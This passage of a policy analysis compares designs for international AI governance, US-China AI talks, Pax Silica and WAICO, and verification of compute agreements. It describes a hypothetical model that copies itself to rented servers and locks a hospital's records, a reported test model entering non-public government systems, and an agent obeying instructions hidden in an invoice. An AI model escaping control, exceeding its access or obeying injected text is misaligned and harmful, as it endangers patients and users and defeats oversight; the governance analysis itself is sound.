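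Political control is another concern. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have allowed an advisory council to change the wording of the UN's annual report by a two-thirds majority. On a council of 30, 20 members could have removed a politically awkward sentence. The proposal was meant to win political support, but the General Assembly created the panel without such a council. The Assembly could still change this arrangement when it reviews the panel. The UK government states that neither governments nor industry influenced the content of the first full safety report.

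A merger would also tie the safety report to a body that the United States voted against, which could reduce the report's standing in Washington. If the Assembly later weakened or ended the panel, governments would have no second assessment to use.

CFR notes that the UN panel's short briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. A merged panel could therefore react quickly to a new danger only by accepting a less thorough review.

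For now, the case for two reports is stronger. They could share a body of evidence and a publication schedule, with the safety report coming out early in the year and the panel's report before the Global Dialogue. Different chairs would also help, because governments that want a second opinion do not get a fully independent one while Bengio leads both.

### Which body would do each job?

The table compares how the proposals assign the five jobs of an international system. Camelli and de Mooij leave the division of labour open, so their row is based on what existing bodies already do. The table omits Jones's letter because Jones does not assign any of the jobs in the published extracts.

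| Proposal | Assess the science | Agree norms | Collect reports and check compliance | Respond to emergencies | Widen access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate summits (Velasco and colleagues) | The independent safety report | The Track 1 governments | A small secretariat follows up promises; security institutes test models | No body named | Track 2 discusses it |
| UN roadmap (Camelli and de Mooij) | The UN panel | The General Assembly | National regulators, using a UN testing framework | No body named | Regional centres and a voluntary fund |
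| Division of labour | The UN panel and the safety report | The UN for broad aims; the OECD for detailed principles | The OECD collects reports; security institutes test models | National authorities | The UN and the ITU |
| Council of Europe convention | No body named | The participating governments | Governments report on themselves; national bodies oversee compliance | No body named | No body named |
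| Framework convention | To be decided in the treaty | Meetings of the participating governments | A later protocol | A later protocol | A later protocol |
| Inspection agency (Belfield) | Security institutes and the safety report | The summits at first, then the agency | The agency, with inspectors | No body named | The agency |
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | No body named | The certification body | The body checks countries; countries check companies | Certified countries | Certified countries keep access to one another's markets |

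Emergency response is the task the designs cover least. It is not a main task in any of them, even though governments would have the least time to improvise in a serious incident.

### One incident under two designs

Suppose a company in California is testing a new model inside its own network. Engineers discover that the model has copied itself to rented servers in Malaysia. The copy has broken into a hospital network in Brazil and locked the patients' records. The company shuts down the original, but the copy is still running.

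If existing bodies divided the work, the company would probably call CAISI, the American testing institute, although no international rule would require it to. CAISI could warn its partners in the network of institutes. Brazil and Malaysia were not in the network when Velasco and colleagues listed its members, so officials there might first hear of the break-in from cybersecurity agencies, the hospital or a journalist. Malaysian authorities would have to find the server company and have it disconnect the machines. Brazilian technicians would need to know how the model broke in, but the Californian company might hesitate to share details that could help other attackers.

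A UN coordinator could shorten this search if it already had a list of contacts in every country. Within minutes, it could tell CAISI whom to call in Brasília and Kuala Lumpur, but it could not order anyone to answer. Later, Brazil and the United States could describe the incident in the OECD's common format, and the UN panel could write a brief about it. Both documents would help other countries prepare, but they probably would not appear until weeks after the hospital needed its records.

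Now suppose Belfield's agency is fully working and the United States, Brazil and Malaysia all belong to it. The American regulator would have known about the model before training began and would have a risk assessment on file. It could stop further work at the company, and the agency's experts could check whether its security had met the agreed standard. If other developers used the same safeguards, the agency could warn their regulators before a second model escaped. Governments would also have an account of the incident from someone other than the company or the American authorities.

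The agency would still have trouble with the copy in Malaysia. It monitors for the huge groups of chips that developers need for training, and a single running copy could be too small to notice. It would also have no power to switch off a rented server or repair a hospital's network, so Malaysian officials and the server company would have to stop the copy that Monday.

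## Will the United States and China take part in the same system?

Most plans for stronger rules on frontier AI would fail if either the United States or China kept inspectors out of its data centres. Each government now leads an AI grouping that the other has not joined. The two did agree in September 2026 to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but they have not publicly explained how the warnings will work.

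### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at that year's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The United States skipped the leaders' session there, as Tanner and colleagues note. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. Ten are in Africa, 12 are in Asia, and the rest include Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia, Belarus and Russia, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

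According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), WAICO will be an independent organisation of governments with its headquarters in Shanghai. It will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, promote cooperation on AI and help to make the technology "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua, China's state news agency, mentions no duty to test models, report incidents or admit inspectors, and gives no budget or starting date. The 29 countries became founding members by signing the agreement, but a treaty organisation normally needs ratifications before it can begin work.

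The best argument for WAICO is that it begins with countries that other bodies tend to admit late or not at all. Founding members can influence its budget and choice of staff, while the countries that later endorsed the G7's Hiroshima code had no such influence. China can also offer these countries AI models, since several Chinese companies publish ones that anyone can download. At the Shanghai conference that followed the signing, China's planning agency released an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing power and security. Such help may be more useful than another declaration to a health ministry that wants a translation tool in its own language.

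Critics doubt that WAICO, which is based in Shanghai, would ever embarrass a Chinese developer. Guey and colleagues had already described the proposal as an attempt to found a rival to existing institutions. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, which suggests that the UN did not see WAICO simply as a competitor. But the reports of the signing name no G7 country among the members. If WAICO published safety standards, American companies would have little reason to follow them.

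### The American-led Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. According to Tanner and colleagues, the initiative aims to secure the supply of semiconductors, AI and rare earths, a group of metals needed for many electronic components. Ten partners joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24. The new partners were Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

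In July the State Department invited bids for three agreements to fund work on the project, each worth between $1 million and $50 million. It wants a digital platform that records where chips, AI equipment and minerals came from, so that trusted shipments can pass through customs faster. Panama's ports and customs authorities will try it first, and other members could adopt it if the trial succeeds.

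None of this deals with the safety of the models that companies train on the chips. The June summit also produced a statement on AI opportunity, which the United States and 34 other countries signed, but its theme was economic growth.

Pax Silica's main advantage is that its members and Taiwan control things that AI developers need, such as ASML's chip-printing machines and TSMC's factories. Chatham House calls the initiative a "coalition of capabilities", based on economic exchange rather than shared democratic values. It cites the AI scholar Anton Leicht, who thinks such a coalition could eventually be stronger than one based on values. A member that gains customers and investment has a reason to stay even when it dislikes the American president.

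However, members that joined for trade benefits such as faster chip shipments may not agree to anything else, including limits on how the chips are used. Beijing also objects to arrangements of this kind. When a reporter asked on 16 November about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, as Zeng (2026) reports in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*.

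The two groupings are less exclusive than that exchange suggests. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement three weeks after joining Pax Silica. Brazil, which already adheres to the OECD's AI principles, signed it too. Smaller countries evidently see a benefit in joining both sides' projects, and neither project has so far required them to choose.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed since 2024

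Officials from the two countries held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on a narrow but important point, that humans rather than AI should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. The table's May entry is based on Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026), and its entry for the September trade talks is based on Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Shenzhen entries come from AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

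| Meeting in 2026 | What the two sides agreed or did | What they only discussed or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Trump and Xi in Beijing, May | They signed nothing on AI | Guardrails for AI |
| Trade officials in the United States, September | They held a first AI dialogue as part of the trade talks | The follow-up |
| Trump and Xi in Washington, September | They set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents | Who would run the channel, and what counts as an incident |
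| Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, November | Humans should take part in major military decisions that involve AI, by the American account | What "minimum guardrails" would require |

The September agreement went a little further than Trump had led people to expect. Just before the meeting, he said that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The leaders added no limits on AI, but they created two ways for officials to keep talking.

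The two governments then gave the new forum different names. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcement, which called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" after Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese announcement, which called it the "AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House had said the leaders agreed on the new term. The difference is harmless by itself, but if the two sides give different accounts of something as simple as a name, they may also remember more complicated promises differently.

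Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has given the fullest description of the dialogue's purpose. In a speech on 10 November he said it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary mentioned risks and benefits but neither of these subjects. The next round was due in November, but by the 17th neither government had announced a separate date.

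### Who would answer the alert?

A warning channel works only if both sides know when to use it. The EconoTimes article reports that public statements do not explain who will staff the channel, which incidents the governments must report or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* comparing the plan with Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. LaRoche argued that without common criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

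A recent accident shows how hard it would be to set a threshold. In June 2026, while OpenAI was training and testing a model internally, the model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health insurance statistics. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records.

Suppose the same thing had happened to a Chinese health ministry. Chinese security staff would see an intruder whose traffic came from an American company. OpenAI might consider it a minor testing error and investigate for several days before telling anyone in Washington. If the two governments had agreed to report any unauthorised entry into a foreign government's systems, an American official would have to call Beijing that day. Under an agreement that covered only incidents causing serious damage, nobody would call, and Chinese officials would have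 to guess whether the intrusion was deliberate.

The Shenzhen understanding on military AI has similar gaps. Bessent told CNBC that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He didn't define a major action, so the wording might cover a missile strike on a city and exclude a drone that chooses its own target. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. A government could also comply by having an officer approve a machine's recommendation within seconds.

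Even so, the two governments are talking about a subject that the UN has ruled out for its scientific panel and Global Dialogue. The leaders may have been able to make their promise about human involvement because it doesn't require either military to reveal its software.

### The dangers both governments recognise

American and Chinese officials describe some of the risks in similar terms. In Washington, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026). At Shenzhen, Xi again called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent's list for the dialogue included keeping human judgment in command.

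The most detailed case for a wider consensus is GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article on the website of a Geneva security institute. It draws on a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a research organisation, and names four dangers that concern policymakers in very different political systems:

- Cyberattack. Models could help attackers to damage power supplies, hospitals or the systems that control nuclear weapons.
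- Biological and chemical weapons. A model could make it easier for a terrorist to design a new pathogen.
- Mass manipulation. AI could persuade people with a precision and on a scale that earlier propaganda never reached.
- Loss of control. A highly autonomous system could act in ways that its operators can't predict or stop.

The United States and China most clearly share an interest in preventing cyberattacks, since neither government gains if a criminal gang shuts down its banks. Before the Beijing meeting in May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that Chinese models would soon match the ability of the newest American ones to find software flaws, and that each country would therefore face attacks that used the other's technology. Bessent said that month that Washington and Beijing would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

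The article also finds similar tools. South Korea's AI law and a framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, both single out models whose training takes roughly 10²⁶ calculations. A draft bill in the US Congress would use a comparable figure. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second would need more than 3,000 years to complete 10²⁶, and 10,000 such chips working together would need about 116 days. Only a developer with a large data centre could reach that threshold, so regulators could leave most companies alone.

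American and Chinese rules on testing and incidents also have similar aims. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia, a Chinese AI safety organisation, have published a framework that calls for tests of extreme risks before release. The US government has asked developers for up to 30 days of access to the most advanced models before release. California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, New York has set a deadline of about 72 hours, and Chinese frameworks call for rapid reporting.

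These examples are good evidence that experts and officials in both countries worry about the same things, but much weaker evidence that the governments agree, because the article combines laws, draft bills, voluntary schemes and a laboratory's own framework. The American incident rules come from two states and do not bind the federal government. The article's heading also describes the four risks as undisputed, but its text describes loss of control as the most debated of them and the science as still uncertain.

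### Why shared worries have not produced shared rules

The United States and China could fear the same AI accident and still disagree about who is likely to cause it. In November, Bessent said that Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. On that view, the United States should respond to the danger by moving faster than China, and a rule that slowed both countries equally would not help.

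On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered chips in other countries' data centres, where Chinese companies could rent computing power. The most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence was still Nvidia's second-tier H200. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips.

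The leaders discussed AI despite the timing, but the restrictions reduce what each side can offer the other. American officials do not want to trade chips for safety promises, and the more China relies on its own chips, the less Washington could gain by threatening to withhold American ones.

The leaders also want different things from rules. BigGo Finance reports that Trump told APEC leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. On the same day he told an interviewer that some minimum guardrails would be good, but said that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Both statements can be true if the guardrails only involve exchanging information, but they would be difficult to reconcile with compulsory tests.

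China speaks more warmly of international rules than the United States does, but Chatham House thinks Beijing cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. A Chinese developer could describe its safety tests to the UN or to WAICO without allowing anyone to repeat them. The United States objects to binding rules themselves, because it can regulate its own companies whenever it chooses and sees no need to let other countries do so.

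Despite these objections, the two countries could agree on measures that neither restrict companies nor open their laboratories to outsiders, such as the alert channel. The shared risk thresholds that governments promised at Seoul would be much harder to agree on, because a threshold is of little use unless someone can check whether a model has crossed it.

### What other countries want and what they can offer

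Middle powers, such as Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, have influence and some AI capacity but do not lead frontier development. Most want reliable access to the best models, and they saw how quickly they could lose it in June, when an American order cut off Anthropic's newest models. Chatham House thinks anxiety about access has made them less willing to pursue strict rules. A government that hopes to attract an American data centre will hesitate to pass a law that the owner dislikes.

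Developing countries also put access first, but many of them need more basic things: computing power, data in their own languages and people who know how to use both. At the UN's Global Dialogue in July, Guterres called for guaranteed access for developing countries. Some specialists whom Tanner and colleagues brought together saw that meeting as the first real chance for governments from the global South to influence how the world governs AI.

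In September 2026 about 20 countries and the European Union issued a joint statement on human control of advanced AI. A common position can strengthen countries that would have little influence separately, but signing one does not let them into a laboratory. To affect how companies develop frontier models, they would have to use what they already have:

1. Parts of the supply chain. The Netherlands, Taiwan and several mineral producers could refuse to supply developers that ignored agreed safety rules. Many of them now work with Washington through Pax Silica, however, so they are more likely to use this power against Chinese developers than American ones.

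2. Customers and sites. The EU can set conditions for selling AI to its citizens. A country that hosts large data centres could make incident reports a condition of the permit. One country that did this alone might lose the investment to a neighbour, so the hosts would need to act together.

3. Testing. Britain's AI Security Institute examines advanced models, and other governments have similar institutes. Testers in Africa and Asia could help both powers by looking for the language weaknesses that the UN panel described.

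4. Local help in an emergency. Local officials can have a server disconnected if a dangerous model is running on it, which neither Washington nor Beijing can rely on doing from abroad.

The first two give other countries a way to put pressure on developers, and the last two give the leading powers a reason to cooperate. A fair exchange might combine them by giving computing time and early security warnings to countries that agree to report incidents and help with testing. WAICO and Pax Silica both offer benefits to members, but neither has announced such an exchange.

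### Three expectations about what happens next

Some analysts expect the United States and China to begin by cooperating on a few narrow dangers. *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) argues that a sweeping agreement to slow AI looks unlikely, but that the worst risks offer an opening. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the governments could start by exchanging non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could get in the way. The GCSP article points to civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, where countries began with practical measures and built larger systems later.

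The September channel fits this expectation. It requires little of either side, and both could benefit the first time a model escaped or a criminal used one to attack a bank. The argument's weakness is its assumption that small agreements lead to larger ones. The 2024 Geneva talks had no second round under Biden, and the Lima statement on nuclear weapons came with no way to check it. The alert channel could likewise go unused.

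Others would start without the United States, China or both. The Financial Action Task Force began with 16 members and eventually drew in most of the world, including China. Britain could try the same approach with its Manchester Compact. A small group could start at once and have procedures ready if Washington or Beijing later decided to join.

A coalition without the United States would have authority over very few frontier developers, and American companies would raise the same objection to one without China as to a G7 agreement. Money is also a problem, because a coalition that could not afford its own expert testers would depend on the companies it was supposed to check. Chatham House compares the €1 billion that the EU set aside to enforce its AI Act with industry estimates that the largest cloud companies will invest $527 billion in 2026.

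The third expectation is that serious progress will come only after a crisis. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only when the costs of inaction are too great to ignore. It gives four reasons why governments are unlikely to act sooner: the United States and China are racing each other, international institutions are weak, companies have far more money and expertise than their regulators, and countries increasingly disagree about basic facts.

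The prediction has some historical support, since the 2008 financial crisis led to the creation of the Financial Stability Board within months. But the fourth reason also counts against it. Regulators can examine a failed bank's accounts, whereas investigators may not know whether an AI system that damaged a power grid malfunctioned or was following orders from a criminal or a foreign army. If the United States and China could not agree beforehand on what evidence to accept, they might blame each other during the crisis, and a disaster could end the talks instead of speeding them up.

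The paper also appeared six months before Trump and Xi set up their dialogue, so its description of a "standstill" is now slightly too strong. The leaders acted before any catastrophe, although the software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model found had already alarmed officials. Their agreement was modest, and Chatham House never claimed that governments would do nothing before a crisis.

| Expectation | Events that would favour it | Events that would count against it |
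|---|---|---|
| Narrow issues first | The two governments name the officials who run the channel, publish a list of reportable incidents or test a model together | A serious incident occurs and neither side uses the channel |
| A coalition without one or both giants | Several governments adopt the same tests or incident form, and developers agree to take part | Members drop a rule after American or Chinese pressure |
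| Progress after a crisis | Both powers accept outside checks within months of a major accident | Both powers accept them without an accident, or an accident leads only to accusations |

The events of autumn 2026 fit the first expectation best, but only weakly, because the two governments have so far agreed to little more than talks. The expectations are also compatible. In a crisis, a working channel would help the two powers establish what had happened, and they could adopt a coalition's testing methods afterwards.

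Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where tariffs will probably take up much of their time. They could make the channel considerably more useful by announcing which office in each capital will answer and what it must report. This would not require an agreement on chips or any limit on their companies.

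## How could competing powers share the risks?

The alert channel that Presidents Trump and Xi set up in September 2026 is a way to share warnings. Rival states could also share restraint, access to the technology and the cost of accidents. These four kinds of risk-sharing work differently:

- Sharing warnings: a state tells others about an accident or a threat in time for them to act.
- Sharing restraint: rivals accept the same limits and check that the others are keeping them.
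- Sharing access: states that follow agreed rules receive models or computing power in return.
- Sharing losses: states decide in advance who will compensate victims, and pool money for accidents that one payer could not cover.

Rivals should find warnings the easiest to share, because a state can send one without slowing its own research. Restraint is the hardest for them, because a state that stops while its rival continues could lose its lead.

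### Sharing warnings

A hotline lets named officials in two capitals reach each other within hours. Incident reports are slower, but they let many countries compare what went wrong. Suppose a bank in Singapore finds that its AI agent followed instructions hidden in an invoice and sent money to a criminal. A call from Singapore's cybersecurity agency could let banks in Brazil switch off the same agent that evening. A report in the OECD's common format would arrive later, but it might help officials discover that three other agents had the same weakness.

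Few countries seem ready for either. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by Chinese and foreign experts, used public information to assess 24 countries. About two-thirds had fairly stable arrangements for spotting new risks. Only about a quarter had such arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and fewer than 30% had them for notifying other countries and holding joint exercises. The assessment would miss confidential arrangements, so the true position may be somewhat better.

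A warning can also show a rival how to attack. If Washington tells Beijing how a model broke into a power company's network, Chinese hackers could try the same method on companies that have not yet repaired their software. The first alert could therefore name the affected product and the immediate remedy, leaving the method for a later alert once the repair is ready.

Governments could practise with an invented incident, so they would not have to reveal a real flaw. The report cites Polaris II, an exercise in April 2026 in which the World Health Organization and several countries rehearsed their response to a disease outbreak. An AI version would quickly show whether participants answered each other's calls.

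### When would restraint pay?

Suppose two rivals have agreed to stop training more powerful models, and one is thinking of cheating. Racing alone would give it an advantage worth A. It would also raise the chance of a disaster by q, and that disaster would cause each country a loss of L. The other country would detect the cheating with probability d and impose a penalty worth S, such as cutting off its chip supply.

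Cheating does not pay if the advantage is no greater than the expected costs:

A ≤ qL + dS

As an invented example, let A be 10, q be 0.04, L be 100 and S be 12. The extra risk of disaster offsets 0.04 × 100, or 4, of the cheat's gain of 10. The threat of a penalty has to offset the other 6. Since the full penalty is 12, the rival's chance of detecting the cheating, d, must be at least 0.5.

The answer depends heavily on q, the figure about which governments know least.

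| A government's estimate of q | Expected loss from the extra risk | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | None |
| 0.04 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 75% |
| −0.03 | −3 | Over 100%, which is impossible |

Suppose the two countries set up inspections that catch half of all violations. A government that puts q at 0.04 will keep the agreement. A rival that puts q at 0.01 expects to gain 10 by cheating and to lose 1 from the extra risk and 6 from the penalty, so it cheats. The first government can work this out and will refuse to sign, even though both have been honest about their estimates.

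A negative q means that a government thinks its own lead makes the world safer. Bessent came close to this view when he called American laboratories' lead the best defence against AI cyberattacks. In this example, even perfect inspections would not stop a government with a negative q from racing.

A scientific assessment that both sides trusted could bring their estimates of q closer together. A heavier penalty could also help. If the penalty S were 18 instead of 12, inspections that caught half of all violations would be just enough to deter the government that estimates q at 0.01. But few countries could impose a penalty that large on the United States or China.

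### Why an agreement may run out of time

The simple model leaves out time. A country that detects cheating after its rival has built a decisive lead may be able to do little about it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyzes a more detailed game in which a leading country and a follower both pause.

In Gan's main example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly breaks the pause gets 3.2 if the other finds out too late, but only 1.0 if the other finds out in time and resumes its own development. Cheating could therefore gain a country 0.7 compared with pausing, but timely detection would lower its payoff by 2.2. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%.

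The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because it can learn less from the leader as the gap closes. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that began two years into the pause would catch up in less than six months. The countries would need about twice as much monitoring to have the same 32% chance of detecting it in time.

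In the example, after about 19 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. The agreement could last nearly 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but it could not start if monitoring cost twice as much.

Agreeing to a pause is even harder for powers with nearly equal computing power. If the follower had as much as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the first day, and the agreement would never be worth making. The United States now has far more computing power than China, and in this model that makes a pause easier. The advantage will shrink if Chinese chipmakers catch up.

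Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so 19 months is not a forecast. The game also assumes that even a temporary lead is valuable. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheated from the start of a three-year pause would overtake the leader, but the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts in every field.

But the basic mechanism is convincing. A pause that lets countries keep adding chips makes cheating quicker every month, even if neither side trains a better model. Negotiators would probably have to limit new chips as well, or agree to end the pause before the danger of cheating grew too large. They might also want much better odds than 32%, which removes the incentive to cheat but would still let a country that cheated anyway succeed about two times in three.

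### What inspectors could check, and what they would learn

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for checking international AI agreements. It found that they could work well for chips inspectors already knew about but poorly for hidden ones. The table combines these findings with the likely exposure of a country's secrets.

| What inspectors would check | How well they could do it today | What a rival might learn |
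|---|---|---|
| The use of chips in known data centres | Well, if they had constant physical access | Spare capacity, the layout of equipment and perhaps training methods |
| Deliveries of new chips | Well, because few factories make them | How fast each country plans to expand |
| Hidden data centres | Fairly well for very large sites, badly for small ones | Which intelligence methods the other side uses |
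| Whether a finished model is dangerous | Badly, because experts have no conclusive test | The model's abilities, and its weights if testers got full access |

In a known data centre, inspectors could watch the equipment with tamper-proof cameras, measure the electricity and network traffic, and repeat some of the calculations the operator declared. If they were still unsure, they could ask the operator to switch the chips off. New chips are traceable because the supply chain is narrow. For example, only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need.

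Hidden sites are the main weakness. Very large data centres need distinctive cooling equipment, which satellites can usually see, but a small one can look like any other commercial building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's attempt to trace the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips from open sources. Epoch could name the owners of 15.7 million, but had matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. It had looked only for large sites, and intelligence agencies could presumably find more.

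The checks also measure computing power instead of danger. When American and Soviet inspectors checked compliance with a 1987 missile treaty, they could tell missile types apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that there is no comparable measurement for harmful behaviour in AI. An inspector could confirm that a company had used 10,000 chips for a month and still not know whether the resulting model could design a pathogen.

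Some checks tell an inspector roughly where a chip is but not what it is doing. In one method, a trusted computer sends a message to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends testing such methods on American export controls first, because later AI agreements could use them too. But China might reasonably distrust a system that the United States had designed to deny it chips.

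More thorough checks generally expose more sensitive information. A list of every large data centre would help a rival verify an agreement, but it could also be used to choose targets in a war. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a similar difficulty with nuclear safety. The United States could share complex safety technology only with countries it trusted, because close technical cooperation risked exposing sensitive information on both sides. Gan's monitoring costs do not include this loss of secrecy, so a real agreement might be harder to sustain than the one in the example.

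Researchers have proposed mathematical proofs that would let a company show how much training it had done without revealing the model. If such proofs became reliable, they could help an agreement more than extra inspectors would, because China and the United States would have to reveal less.

### The 2025 proposal to prevent superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, possibly lasting decades, to the development of superintelligence. People could continue to use existing AI systems.

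The plan sets these limits:

- No one may train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations requires approval and monitoring.
- Smaller training runs are free of controls.
- Any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, must be in a monitored building. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Researchers may not work on better ways to build general-purpose AI, or on methods that would defeat the checks. They may continue with narrower uses such as self-driving cars.

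The ban would start at 10²⁴ training calculations, a hundredth of the threshold that South Korean law and a Chinese framework use to identify advanced models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, needed about four times the permitted amount, so the plan would forbid companies to train some models that the public already has.

The restriction on research is the most unusual part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a developer could do with 10²⁴ calculations what had once taken 27 times as many. A limit on computing power alone would gradually stop working, and ordinary home computers might eventually be enough to reach the same ability.

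A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips, inspectors would have continuous access to the monitored buildings, and officials would interview researchers. The plan assumes that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research. The coalition would use export controls and sanctions against countries that broke the rules or refused to join, and could then disrupt their projects.

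Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and America's technological lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information. They also accept that a government could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers to strengthen authoritarian rule. But they argue that superintelligence would probably concentrate power much more, perhaps in the hands of ten people or fewer.

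The limit of 16 chips also looks very hard to enforce. Satellites could not realistically find so small a group, so the coalition would depend on sales records, informers and honest declarations. The proposal would be much easier to verify if it focused on large data centres, but that would leave more room for a small secret project.

Ending the halt could be almost as difficult as starting it. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for a consensus that experts can control superintelligence. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the conditions for relaxing limits should be unambiguous, but that research progress rarely is. Chinese scientists might announce that they had solved the problem while American scientists disagreed. The same paper predicts that states will want a plausible way out in case their view of the risks changes. But a country that can leave easily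 can also prepare to race while still a member.

The proposal's supporters would answer that a 10% chance of extinction justifies these costs. In the simple model, a government that put q at 0.10 would have no reason to cheat. But a government that stopped alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. Both governments would have to believe in the danger at about the same time, and according to the proposal, neither yet believes in it strongly enough to halt development. The proposal therefore also sets out smaller steps, beginning with greater openness between the two countries.

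### Access in return for compliance

Governments could offer benefits, such as computing time, to countries that accept safety rules. Suppose Kenya wants to build a medical translation tool but lacks the chips. A supplier could give Kenya a year of computing time if it agrees to report incidents and have its system tested. If Kenya stopped reporting, the supplier could decline to renew the arrangement.

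The idea for how rival powers could share AI's risks comes from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons and kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. Hatz describes a proposal by O'Keefe called "Chips for Peace", in which participating countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and withhold essential supplies from countries that did not join. Belfield proposes a nuclear-style inspection agency and a register of every advanced chip, each with its own identity number, so that auditors could check whether a chip was still where its buyer said.

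Suppliers have a stronger position in AI than in nuclear energy. According to Belfield, each of the sensitive nuclear goods that exporting countries control has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A country that lost its chip supplier would have trouble finding another.

The main objection is that access spreads the dangerous capability along with the useful one. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A model that helps a ministry find flaws in hospital software can also find flaws in the software of a neighbouring country's hospitals. If a government receives the model's weights, it can remove the safeguards, and thieves can copy the weights.

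Defenders of the idea can reply that a supplier can keep the model on its own computers and let approved users send it requests, without handing over the weights. The supplier can then block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and cut off users who break the rules. Withholding access is also risky, because a country that gets nothing from the safety system may download a model that comes with no conditions.

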